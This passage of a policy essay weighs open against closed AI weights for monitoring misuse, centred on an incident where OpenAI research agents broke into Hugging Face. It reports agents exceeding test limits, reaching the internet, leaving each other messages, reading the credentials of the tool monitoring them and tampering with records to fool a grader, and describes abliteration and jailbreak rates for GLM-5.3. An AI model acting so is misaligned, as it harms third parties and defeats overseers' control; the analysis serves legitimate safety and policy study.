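This is good evidence that open weights can help people investigate misuse. Hugging Face could use GLM-5.2 at once, without anyone's approval. But the model helped the investigators find out what the attacker had done, not who the attacker was. They could have done the same analysis with a closed model if its provider had approved them beforehand. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its programme for trusted security users after the attack. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models",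 and advised other companies to set up a capable model on their own machines before they need one.

### What OpenAI knew, and when

OpenAI had much more evidence than Hugging Face but took longer to understand it. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, OpenAI did not yet suspect its own models and asked, as a customer, whether the break-in had affected its data.

On 19 July a security tool alerted OpenAI's staff to unusual activity in their research network. They traced it to ExploitGym and began stopping the tests. At first they saw no connection with Hugging Face. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and warned the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. Its investigators had also found the same account on the outside service and the name of an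 OpenAI server. Once the two companies compared their evidence, the source of the attack was fairly clear.

OpenAI (2026), in *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation*, named its models on 21 July and wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". That was true of the activity that set off the alert, but according to the technical report, that activity was an intrusion into OpenAI's own network, separate from the attack on Hugging Face. The alert came six days after the attack had ended. Reuters had reported that OpenAI realised its responsibility only after reading of the break-in. According to Paganini's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Hugging Face for Days Before Being Detected* (2026), OpenAI replied that the Reuters story had "several inaccuracies" but did not specify them. A month later, OpenAI's own chronology agreed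 with Reuters on when it had realised its responsibility.

OpenAI had missed earlier chances to act. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) admits that one of the company's teams saw agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission in late May. The people who led the response to a related failure in July did not know how significant those messages were. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that a security tool also raised an alarm on 27 June, and staff on duty decided the test could continue.

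| Date in 2026 | Event | Who knew at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents use the internet without permission and leave one another messages | A team inside OpenAI |
| 27 June | A security tool flags suspicious activity during a test | OpenAI's staff on duty |
| 5 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken over an internal service | OpenAI's incident responders |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which did not know whose agents they were |
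| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | The public, but not the source |
| 19 July | OpenAI receives an alert about its own network | OpenAI, which saw no connection yet |
| 20 July | The companies compare evidence | Both companies |
| 21 July | OpenAI names its models | The public |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report | The public, including the earlier warnings |

The table supports the view that outsiders can miss serious failures inside a company. For about seven weeks before the break-in became public, everyone who had seen the warning signs worked for OpenAI. The victim noticed the attack but could not publicly identify its source, and even after 21 July outsiders depended on OpenAI for the remaining details. Fortune (2026) reported that on 23 July Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, avoided journalists' questions about the incident, while the company promised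 details without giving a date. By late August, Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI, and other states had asked it to preserve documents.

Defenders of closed models can also cite this attack. Once OpenAI's staff started looking, they connected it to their own models in about a day, and they later used their records to reconstruct much of it to the minute. They could also stop it. By 23 July they had shut down the work involving that family of research models, and two days later they ended all training and use of the main one. They encrypted its weights and stored them where even OpenAI's researchers could not use them. On 29 July they found and shut down another little-used version that their search had missed. If a criminal had been running an open-weight model on rented computers, nobody could have withdrawn the model, and Hugging Face would have had no other company to supply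 the other half of the evidence.

### An honest accident is the easy case

OpenAI's staff had no reason to protect the agents, and once they understood what had happened, the company admitted it within about a day. An executive who had deliberately directed the models at a competitor might have prevented an investigation, restricted access to the records or had them deleted, and Hugging Face would still have had only its own evidence. The incident shows that a company can trace an accident to its own models, but it gives much less reason to expect a company to expose deliberate misuse by its leaders.

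It also shows that a company's monitoring can be a target. During the intrusion into OpenAI's network on 19 July, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool that had raised the alarm a few hours earlier. OpenAI found that some agents had tried to tamper with the records of their work, usually to fool the automatic grader rather than human reviewers. None of the attempts it observed changed the logs its monitors see. An insider trying to avoid human attention would probably be more careful about what he left in the logs.

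Before July, OpenAI monitored models' written reasoning mainly when staff used AI for coding, and it covered research tests less. It has since extended this monitoring and believes the present system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That may well be right, but OpenAI made the estimate when it already knew what to look for.

On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI named its models, Anthropic announced that some of its own models had also got into real systems during hacking tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) lists Mythos 5 and an internal research model among them. Tarre's *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a model might have reached the internet and found three incidents across six of them. Those six runs are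 about one in every 23,500 reviewed.

The headline of Chan's *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (2026) adds that two of the three organisations had not noticed the intrusions. Their own monitoring had failed, and Anthropic found those intrusions by searching its records. If it had not searched, or had not told anyone, the victims might never have known. Despite the headline, the Claude models had not broken out of anything. The testing company Irregular had left an internet connection open through a misunderstanding, and the models' instructions described everything they encountered as a simulation.

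Meta disclosed a similar case in August. In The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), a spokesperson for Irregular called it the same test-environment problem that Anthropic had already disclosed. So models from three leading developers had entered other people's systems during tests, and the public heard about all three cases within about two weeks. Such accidents probably began before that summer, but nobody outside the companies can say how many there were.

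### What published weights would have changed

In OpenAI's post of 21 July, Clem Delangue of Hugging Face wrote that AI safety "won't be solved by any single company working in secret". The incident supports him on secrecy about testing, since Hugging Face would have liked to know in May what one of OpenAI's teams had seen, but it does not show that OpenAI should have published the weights.

If OpenAI had published the research model in June, Hugging Face could have run it and compared its behaviour with the 17,000 recorded events. A good match would have identified the model but not the attacker. In fact only OpenAI had the model, so anyone who recognised it would have known who was running it, but outsiders could not recognise it because they had nothing to compare the events with. GPT-5.6 Sol was an intermediate case, since outsiders could test it through OpenAI's service. A match would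 have pointed to OpenAI or one of its customers, and OpenAI could have searched its logs for the customer.

Publication would also have given everyone a model that had just shown it could break into a well-defended company. OpenAI expects that other models, including open ones, will soon have comparable abilities. An attack with one of those models may look much the same to the victim as the July attack did to Hugging Face, but the person responsible can say nothing about it.

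Publishing a model's weights would not show what the company does with its own copy, which may be stronger than the version it releases. If its managers use AI to spy on critics, the evidence will be in instructions, access records and internal messages, none of which are released with the weights.

Measurements of what companies disclose also support this. The 2025 *Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, gives 13 companies a score out of 100 for how much they disclose about their flagship models. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40, although the researchers had also changed the questions and added companies. The companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used, and how people use the models and what effects this has. IBM, which publishes weights, scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Alibaba,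 DeepSeek and Meta had also published weights but all scored below average.

Even a well-documented company may not know how a powerful customer uses its system. *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) discusses the Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 AI Safety Index, in which seven experts graded nine companies and ranked Anthropic first. The Washington Post had reported a link between Anthropic's technology and a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that killed around 120 girls. When Bloomberg asked Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, about it, he admitted he did not know how the military had used the system. He maintained that even such a use would not have crossed Anthropic's red lines, because a human had made the final decision. Outsiders can't check any of this, and couldn't even if Claude's weights were public.

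### Letting outsiders look inside

Outsiders would learn more about a company's conduct from its internal records, and OpenAI has given some outsiders access. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and the safety group Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour in the July incident and published their own report. OpenAI initially planned a two-day visit but twice invited them back for more data. They could not question the main research model because OpenAI had restricted access to it. There was too much material for people to read, so the investigators relied largely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to analyse it. One AI analysis understated an agent's deceptive behaviour, which the investigators noticed only when they reviewed the case. Their report still gave the public an account of the agents' reasoning that nobody could have obtained from outside the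 company.

The two groups also tested whether OpenAI would notice misbehaviour by its internal AI agents. Rein and Kaufman (2026), in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, found several previously unknown gaps in the monitoring during three weeks with access to the company's code, documents and staff. Reuters' *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had since fixed all the gaps affecting its production safeguards, but that METR had not checked this. A week later, OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) described the company's current system, in which several automatic layers examine what the agents do before the most serious cases reach a person.

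OpenAI agreed to all of these inspections and could have refused them. In September it also published a voluntary policy, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, with six reports of unexpected or worrying behaviour from the previous six months. Because the policy is voluntary, the company still decides what to investigate and what to call misalignment. This may work for accidents, which its staff generally want to understand, but it is poor protection against the company's leaders, who could withdraw the policy or not apply it to themselves. Mandatory audits and disclosure rules would be more useful against them.

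A legal duty to report agents that use the internet without permission could have applied in late May, more than six weeks before the break-in. But it would have depended on someone inside OpenAI recognising that what the team had seen was important enough to report, and in July the company's own incident leaders still did not know about it.

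## Whether misuse moves to the least monitored model

An operator's investigators can monitor only the people who use that operator's systems. Some defenders of open weights think this defeats the purpose of monitoring. In *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*, Mozilla's chief technology officer, Krikorian (2026), argues that a company's power to cut off users comes from its API contract, so it applies only to the company's own customers. He writes that the people Amodei worries about "were never customers". He adds that most developers of the strongest open weights are outside Washington's reach.

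Some people misuse closed models even when they could use open ones. The spies, extortionists and fraudsters in Anthropic's September report used Claude, through their own accounts or stolen keys, when they could have downloaded a capable open-weight model for free. But if companies monitor closed models more closely, misusers may move to models that nobody monitors, and they will give up less by moving as open models improve.

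The objection that misusers will move to open-weight models assumes that those models are harder to monitor, so it does not support the claim that open AI is easier to monitor. If the objection is right, monitoring closed models prevents less misuse than the operators' reports suggest.

### Marginal risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) turned the idea of marginal risk into a method for assessing the harm a release adds. It followed a recommendation in an earlier policy brief, according to *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening.

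The method has six steps. For phishing emails, an analyst would:

1. say who would send the emails, how, and with what resources;
2. estimate how much phishing there is without open models;
3. list the existing defences, such as spam filters;
4. look for evidence of what open models add, given those defences;
5. ask how easily defenders could adapt;
6. state the assumptions and uncertainties.

The analyst also has to choose something to compare the open model with, such as a web search, older software or a closed model. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that a closed model is safe, because its safeguards can fail too.

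They applied the six steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. None of those six showed on its own that open models had increased the risk, though this did not make them wrong. They judged the marginal risk to be considerable for fake sexual images but low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers had used other tools for this for years and defenders could use the same ones. Most of the 25 authors were academics, but some worked for Meta, Hugging Face, Mozilla and GitHub, which had an interest in open models.

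The finding about software flaws is now out of date. In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had automated the search for such flaws with open models, and they expected the risk to change as models improved. Since then, CAISI has found that GLM-5.2 will build attacks on browser flaws without refusing.

The method itself is still in use. Tse and colleagues use it to decide how thoroughly a developer should evaluate a model before publishing its weights. A model stronger than any closed one needs the most intensive testing and an outside audit, one about as strong as the best closed models needs standardised tests, and one well below them needs only a simplified evaluation. But they complain that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with those already available. They also warn, citing the International AI Safety Report 2026, that small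 increases in risk can add up over many releases even if each looks acceptable.

Suppose each new model raises the risk by 5% over the one before. No single release looks alarming, but after ten the risk is 63% higher (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63). Every published model becomes part of the baseline for the next, so a developer can always compare its model with a rival's recent release. Kapoor and colleagues also acknowledge that their method does not weigh the benefits of a release against its risks and cannot cover dangers nobody has thought of.

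Marginal risk measures how much harm a model adds, so it doesn't capture whether anyone can monitor the misuse. If a fraudster stops using ChatGPT and runs the same scam with a downloaded model, his victims lose the same amount of money. The downloaded model has added no harm, but OpenAI can no longer monitor what he does.

### How good the substitutes are

Someone misusing AI has more reason to move to an open-weight model if it can do the job. The July study by UK AISI measured how well open-weight models can hack. One part gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. Of these, 18 suited people with a technical background but little security experience, and eight normally require ten or more years of security experience. Another part used simulated company networks, such as "The Last Ones", to test whether a model could keep a long attack going.

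GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models released four months earlier on the short tasks, but was almost seven months behind on the simulated networks. UK AISI had found gaps of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. UK AISI puts less weight on the network results because it has fewer networks than short tasks, and because a model that stops partway through an attack may lack either hacking skill or persistence.

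Later measurements gave similar results. Barry, a researcher at Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI, finds in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3 performs about as well as the best closed models did six to seven months earlier. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, updates the July study with three new, better-defended networks.

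| Tests | Open-weight model | Closed model at a similar level | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 |
| UK AISI, short tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 |
| UK AISI, simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Almost 7 |
| Epoch AI, cyber index | GLM-5.3 | The best of 6–7 months earlier | 6–7 |
| UK AISI, new networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 | About 5 |

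The last figure covers the time between the release of Mythos 5 in June and the publication of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in November. UK AISI had warned in July that its results did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the large advances closed models had made that spring, and by December one had. Neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 completed the institute's hardest network, and Anthropic had stronger models by then. The gap between open and closed models had therefore stayed about the same while both became much more dangerous.

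Open-weight models are also cheap to run. In July a full run on "The Last Ones" cost about $85 with either Claude Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On the short tasks that Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro both always solved, Opus cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek cost 28 cents. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that each successful attack by Kimi K3.1 Pro cost about $42.

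An attacker could make about 70 runs with DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. This would help if the attacks failed at random, but less if the model always got stuck at the same step. The July costs are also based on what the developers charge for their own services, and DeepSeek can see the requests of anyone who pays it for access. A criminal who wants privacy has to buy hardware or rent it from a company that doesn't scrutinize its customers.

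How well an open model can replace a closed one depends on the crime. A lag of five months doesn't matter to someone who wants fluent scam emails, because a model several generations old can write them. It matters more to someone who wants to break into a well-defended company. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that Kimi K3, the predecessor of Kimi K3.1 Pro, lacked little basic security knowledge, but that closed models were clearly better at sustaining a long operation and recovering from setbacks.

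### June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter about its strongest models, Mythos and Fable. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic now needed a licence to export or transfer the models, or to give any foreign person access to them, including its own foreign employees. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* reports that Anthropic switched both models off for all customers. Four days later, according to CAISI, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2.

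The security researcher Joshua Saxe saw this as a serious mistake. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, he argued that hackers had held back from using the best models because the operators kept logs, which could later expose the methods and targets of even an attacker who got past the safeguards. GLM-5.2 removed that risk, because anyone with eight Nvidia H200 chips could run it in private and, he thought, easily train it to accept any request. He expected criminals to start selling access to such models. Meanwhile, the government had taken away a model that Anthropic's staff monitored around the clock and that defenders were using to find and fix flaws.

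Saxe was right that the controls could not stop a Chinese company from publishing weights, but GLM-5.2 was a poor substitute for Mythos. On a set of hacking puzzles in CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 solved 39%, while Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier version of the banned model, solved 66% and GPT-5.5 solved 71%. Saxe cited reports that GLM-5.2 was as good as GPT-5.5 or nearly as good, but it did much worse on these puzzles.

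The events of June 2026 are also weak evidence of displacement. Apart from one attempt to copy a model, all the misuse in Anthropic's September report involved the company's weaker Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The letter did not cover those models, so the people misusing them did not have to switch in June, although ordinary customers of Mythos and Fable did. The government lifted the controls after 18 days, once Anthropic had added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*.

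### Evidence that offenders switch

Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported the clearest case of switching. A Chinese-speaking hacker had set up an AI agent to choose and attack targets, using a DeepSeek model and Hermes Agent, a free program with no safety layer of its own. The hacker had also set up two coding tools, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, but used neither for attacks.

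UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* quotes Unit 42's view that the American companies' controls "likely limited their effectiveness for autonomous attacks" and so probably led the attacker to choose DeepSeek. OpenAI confirmed that its safeguards refused some requests and that it eventually disabled an account linked to him. This is what we would expect to see if misuse moves to less monitored models, but Unit 42 was inferring his motive. Security Affairs' *AI Runs the Hack* reports that he exchanged only ten messages with Claude Code, mostly to check the connection, and that he also tried four other Chinese models, so he may have been comparing prices or quality. Cybersecurity Dive adds that one of his attacks through DeepSeek, on a flaw in a program called Langflow, failed.

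Unit 42 discovered all this because the agent accidentally exposed its target lists, passwords and complete session logs to the internet by starting a file server in its home directory. OpenAI had noticed the account linked to the hacker without the help of such an accident. A more careful hacker using DeepSeek might have escaped notice until a victim found him.

Other attackers combine models instead of switching. Security Affairs' *Claude Code and DeepSeek Powered Chinese Cyber Espionage Campaign* describes an operation that used both models in the same intrusions, to rework failed attacks and build fake login pages for stealing passwords. The security company Hunt.io found 2,431 of the operation's files in an open directory on a server in Hong Kong. Anthropic could in principle have seen Claude's part of the work, but not DeepSeek's.

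After Anthropic banned the virology platform, its developers came back to Claude but sent biology questions to more permissive models. Their case is better evidence of displacement than the DeepSeek hacker's, because they made the change after the ban and Anthropic could read their instructions for routing the questions.

However, many serious offenders stayed with Claude even though several strong open-weight models came out in the months that Anthropic's report covers. One of the extortion groups took login tokens from more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all the work, using a model whose operator could read every request. A commenter on Saxe's essay was surprised that criminals had not taken up DeepSeek's V4 models in the same way. He suggested that large models are hard to run at home, and that using them through another company is risky because that company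 may be watching.

Anthropic's report doesn't show how common switching is. The company's logs cover misusers who stay and some who are leaving, but not those who left long ago or never used its models. Krikorian cites a Mozilla estimate that open models do about a third of the world's AI work, but nobody has a comparable figure for their share of misuse.

### When stricter monitoring lowers the total

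Displacement can in theory be large enough to make stricter monitoring backfire. Overall detection is the sum, over all models, of each model's share of misuse multiplied by the chance that somebody detects misuse on it. If *s* is a model's share and *d* its detection rate, then

*D* = *s*₁*d*₁ + *s*₂*d*₂ + …

Suppose 80% of misuse happens on closed models, where operators detect half of it, and 20% on open-weight models, where outsiders detect 5%. Overall detection is then 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 41%. The operators now improve their monitoring and detect 70% of misuse on closed models.

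| | Misuse on closed models | Detected there | Misuse on open-weight models | Detected there | Detected overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 80% | 50% | 20% | 5% | 41% |
| Stricter, nobody moves | 80% | 70% | 20% | 5% | 57% |
| Stricter, many move | 50% | 70% | 50% | 5% | 37.5% |

If no misusers move, the improvement raises overall detection to 57%. If enough of them move to make the split even, overall detection falls to 37.5%, even though every operator can truthfully report a higher detection rate than before.

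With these numbers, the stricter monitoring is worthwhile as long as closed models keep at least 55% of misuse. About 25 of every 80 misusers on closed models could therefore leave before the total detection rate fell below 41%, but in the table 30 leave. If outsiders could raise the detection rate on open-weight models from 5% to 12%, the total would return to 41% despite the even split.

The numbers are invented, and real detection rates are unknown for both kinds of model, but the calculation shows why an operator's own success rate is a poor guide to the safety of the public. It also shows that moving misuse from closed to open-weight models raises the total amount detected only if outsiders detect a larger share of misuse than operators do. None of the evidence about derivatives, exposed computers or public testing suggests that outsiders come close.

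### Misusers who give up, and weaker tools

Some people whom an operator refuses or bans will not bother to run their own model. Suppose the example has 1,000 misusers. At first, operators and outsiders detect 410 of them and miss 590. After the stricter monitoring, 300 people leave the closed models. If all 300 move to open-weight models, 625 of the 1,000 go undetected, 35 more than before.

If 100 of the 300 give up instead, 900 misusers remain, of whom 370 are detected and 530 are not. The detection rate is still about 41%, but 60 fewer people go undetected. As long as at least 37 of the 300 give up, the number of undetected misusers is no higher than it was at first. A government that judged the policy by the detection rate alone would miss most of its benefit.

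Misusers may also do less damage with a weaker model. Suppose all 300 move to open-weight models, and a misuser does on average half as much harm with an open-weight model as with a closed one. If each closed-model misuser causes one unit of harm, undetected misuse causes 400 + 190 × 0.5 = 495 units before the move and 150 + 475 × 0.5 = 387.5 units after it. Undetected harm falls by more than a fifth, even though the detection rate also falls.

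This result could fail to hold for two reasons. First, the people who move are probably more skilled than those who give up, and a skilled attacker can do a lot of harm with a mediocre model, or do the difficult part on a closed model before leaving, as the surveillance consultant in Mali did. Second, the gap between closed and open-weight models matters less each month for any particular crime, because open-weight models eventually become good enough for it.

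### The months of warning

The formula describes a single moment, but an operator's discoveries can be useful later. In November 2025, Anthropic published its account of AI agents carrying out espionage largely on their own. GLM-5.2, which Saxe considers the first open-weight model widely accepted as capable of such long tasks, came out seven months later. Companies that read Anthropic's account had those seven months to prepare for attackers with private copies of such a model.

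UK AISI says the gap between open and closed models gives defenders with access to the strongest closed systems time to prepare. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander makes a similar argument about AI that escapes human control. He writes that if the closed models are safe and about six months ahead, they can provide warning and help people prepare before an open-weight model becomes dangerous.

Even if many misusers eventually move, monitoring closed models can reveal their methods while open-weight models are still catching up. But this warning helps only organisations that can act on it in time. Five months may be enough for a software company to fix its product, but not for a hospital to replace old equipment that nobody maintains.

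Defenders also need access to the stronger models during those months. The controls of June 2026 kept Mythos and Fable from most defenders for 18 or 19 days, about a tenth to a sixth of a lead of four to seven months. Saxe would rather give defenders the best models quickly, even if attackers sometimes get them too, because an attacker who uses a closed model at least leaves a record with its operator.

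## How the answer differs for cyberattacks, biological weapons and fake sexual images

Equipping defenders quickly, as Saxe wants, makes sense against cyberattacks, because a model that can find a flaw in a program can also help the program's owner fix it. A stronger model does much less for a hospital facing a new virus, or for a teenager whose classmates have made a fake nude picture of her. Evidence of misuse also appears in different places. A hacker has to access the victim's computers, while someone planning a biological attack may discuss it only with a chatbot. A fake picture may reach thousands of people without anyone knowing who made it.

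### Cyberattacks and the victim's records

An attacker can run a model at home without anyone seeing his requests, but the attack passes through other people's computers. Those computers usually record log-ins, commands and file transfers, so the victim has some evidence whichever model the attacker used. Hugging Face used an open-weight model to reconstruct the July intrusion from such records. Security companies also find attacks. In August, Axios reported that researchers at one of them, Dream, had discovered an automated attack on Taiwan's government in which the attackers used open-source AI agents.

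There are fewer signs of misuse before an attack, and open weights may have removed one source of them. Criminals wanting AI help often bought malicious chatbots, jailbreaks or stolen API keys from other criminals. Roye Bass of the security company Halcyon explained in Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) that criminals could now download GLM-5.2 and build such tools themselves. Police sometimes infiltrate criminal markets, so each purchase gave them a chance to learn about the buyer, while a download from Hugging Face gives them almost no information. But Axios reported in June that many of the AI-made attack programs researchers had found in real use were poor, because few criminals had the skill to use AI on a large scale.

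### Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3

The July letter's signatories argued that defenders need models as good as the attackers'. Three weeks later, Z.ai made the same case for GLM-5.3. By its own count, its models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, including some in the core of Linux. It also offered to scan open-source projects' code for their maintainers. It could have done the scanning on its own servers without publishing the model's weights, but it released them at the end of August under a licence that permits almost any use.

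On 29 September, Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic concluded that the release had significantly increased the hacking abilities available to malicious people. They conceded that defenders could also benefit. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) gives their detailed results.

| Anthropic's test | GLM-5.3 | Other models |
|---|---|---|
| Complete attacks on known flaws in Chrome (ExploitBench) | 50 of 410 attempts | Claude Mythos Preview: 56 of 410 |
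| Taking full control of a program, 100 tasks | 4% of attempts | Mythos Preview: 6%; Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2: none |
| Cooperating when the user claims to be an authorised tester | 64% | Claude with safeguards: none |
| Cooperating when the user writes the start of its reasoning | 92% | Claude with safeguards: none |
| Cooperating after abliteration | 100% | Not possible for outsiders without the weights |

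A difference of six attacks in 410 attempts is too small to rank the two models. Their scores on ExploitBench were also close. Z.ai reported 54.4% for GLM-5.3, and CAISI had measured 57.2% for Mythos Preview. In the spring, Anthropic had considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. Five months later, anyone could download a model about as good at building attacks. This fits the lag of four to seven months that the UK AI Security Institute had measured for earlier models.

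Fasano and colleagues also had a human expert work with GLM-5.3 for a day. With less than an hour of the expert's attention, the model found several previously unknown flaws in a popular browser and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Anthropic reported the flaws to the browser's maker. The browser maker's security team could have used the model in the same way, so the experiment supports Z.ai's argument as well as Anthropic's.

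The results on safeguards are harder to interpret in Z.ai's favour. Anthropic's staff abliterated the model on their first attempt, using about $4,400 of computing time. The share of harmful requests it refused fell from more than 90% to between 2% and 12%, depending on the test, and it lost almost none of its ability. Criminals can avoid that expense because several developers published abliterated versions within days of the release. Blanco notes, citing a report in The Decoder, that the simulated attacks ran no code. The percentages in the table therefore show how often the model refused to help, but not whether its help would have worked.

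### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

GLM-5.3 is better at finding flaws than at exploiting them, according to Z.ai's figures. The journalists Baptista and Chen report that it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding and confirming flaws, against 83.8% for Claude Mythos 5. On ExploitBench it scored 54.4%, against 78.0% for Mythos 5. In a timed test it completed 105 attack-building tasks in two hours and 130 in six, while Mythos 5 completed 181 and 247. This pattern is mildly good for defenders, who can often fix a flaw without building an attack on it, though they sometimes build attacks to find out which flaws are urgent.

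When a company publishes a fix, however, attackers can compare the old program with the new one to find the flaw. In one of Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 built an attack on a publicly known flaw for $20.40. Customers are in danger until they install the fix, so the defenders' gain depends on how quickly they do.

Suppose 10,000 organisations install a fix at a steady rate over 60 days, and attackers need 30 days to build an attack. When the attack is ready, half the organisations are still unprotected, and they remain so for another 15 days on average. That adds up to 75,000 days of exposure.

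| Attack ready after | Last organisation installs the fix after | Total days of exposure |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 60 days | 75,000 |
| 1 day | 60 days | about 290,000 |
| 1 day | 30 days | about 140,000 |
| 1 day | 17 days | about 75,000 |

If a model cuts the attackers' work to a single day, exposure almost quadruples. Organisations that use AI to install fixes twice as fast are still more exposed than before. In this invented case, they would have to finish in 17 days instead of 60 to return to their original exposure. A browser company that updates its users' computers automatically can do that, but a hospital that has to test each update on its scanners probably cannot.

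The calculation leaves out the flaws that defenders find and fix before any attacker knows of them, which are the best argument for the letter's side. Attackers can no longer use the more than 2,400 flaws that Z.ai counted, or the 10,000 that Anthropic's partners found, against anyone who has installed the fixes. But an attacker needs only one flaw that everybody missed. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, adds that unreliable AI holds defenders back more, because they hesitate to use it on the systems that most need protecting. Irregular's tests give a reason for such caution. According to AsiaOne, GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions in tests separate from the hacking ones. An attacker whose model crashes a server can try another victim, while the server's owner has to repair it. Zhang also cites an early poll in which experts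 leaned towards attackers gaining more, at least in the short term.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, seems to expect the same. OpenAI had signed the July letter, but on 17 August, three days after Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, Brockman published a warning about open-weight models with hacking skills near the best available, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. In the same post, quoted in an article on traeai, he called the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI's strongest models had carried out, a glimpse of "how the capabilities of a typical threat actor will evolve in upcoming months". He was predicting that ordinary criminals would soon be able to carry out similar attacks.

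Nathan Lambert, who co-wrote *The ATOM Report*, observed on 6 October that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3, more than a month after its release. Blanco reports Lambert's view that if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos, there would have been more incidents but the world would have been more or less all right. Lambert admits that he has much to learn about cybersecurity and that the real answer will take years.

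His observation is fair evidence against an immediate catastrophe, which people would have noticed, but much weaker evidence about ordinary misuse. Hugging Face had 17,000 recorded events and still guessed wrongly about the kind of model behind them, so a company robbed in September by someone using GLM-5.3 may not know that the model was involved. Lambert also points out that, according to public information, most known AI-assisted attacks used closed models. That is true, but the operators of closed models read the logs and publish what they find, and nobody can do this for a model on a criminal's own computer, so we would see the same pattern even if open-weight models were behind half the attacks.

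Restricting the best models to approved defenders would also have drawbacks. The Cambridge researcher Hanna Foerster says that some companies give special access to people who study defence, but academics who study attacks find it much harder to get (Hall, *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*). They need to understand attacks to find out what defenders will face, and open weights let them do so without a company's permission.

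### Biological weapons before an attack

Someone who wants to make a biological weapon may ask a model for advice months before doing anything others could notice. If the model is closed, its operator may see the plan. Anthropic learned of the chikungunya project from a blocked request about a grant application, before it knew anything about the laboratory. If the person runs an open model himself, investigators have to wait until he buys materials, uses a laboratory or confides in somebody.

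After a biological attack, doctors may treat the victims without recognising that anyone attacked them. In 1984 members of a religious commune in Oregon deliberately contaminated food in local restaurants, and 751 people fell ill. Health officials noticed the outbreak within days but blamed it on poor hygiene among restaurant workers. The truth came out about a year later, when the commune's leader fell out with some of his followers and publicly accused them.

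Amodei thinks biology may favour attackers much more strongly than hacking does. In Anthropic's reply to the July letter, he worried that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a dangerous virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while defence would take years even in the best case, such as Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop Covid vaccines. US regulators authorised the first vaccine about eleven months after scientists had published the virus's genetic sequence, and vaccinating the population took much longer. Website operators could install the fix for Heartbleed in minutes, but a vaccine has to be tested, manufactured and given to each person, and publishing a model's weights speeds up very little of that.

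Some defences, such as clean indoor air, stocks of good masks and routine testing of waste water, don't depend on knowing the virus in advance. A country that had invested in them would face a smaller asymmetry than Amodei describes. He also says that testing should settle whether his worry is justified. Whether it applies to a particular model depends on how much the model helps someone who has to do the work by hand.

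### What the biology tests can and cannot settle

Before OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers, led by Eric Wallace, retrained the model as they assumed an attacker would. They removed its tendency to refuse and trained it, with access to web search, to be as good as possible at dangerous biology. Then they compared it with other models.

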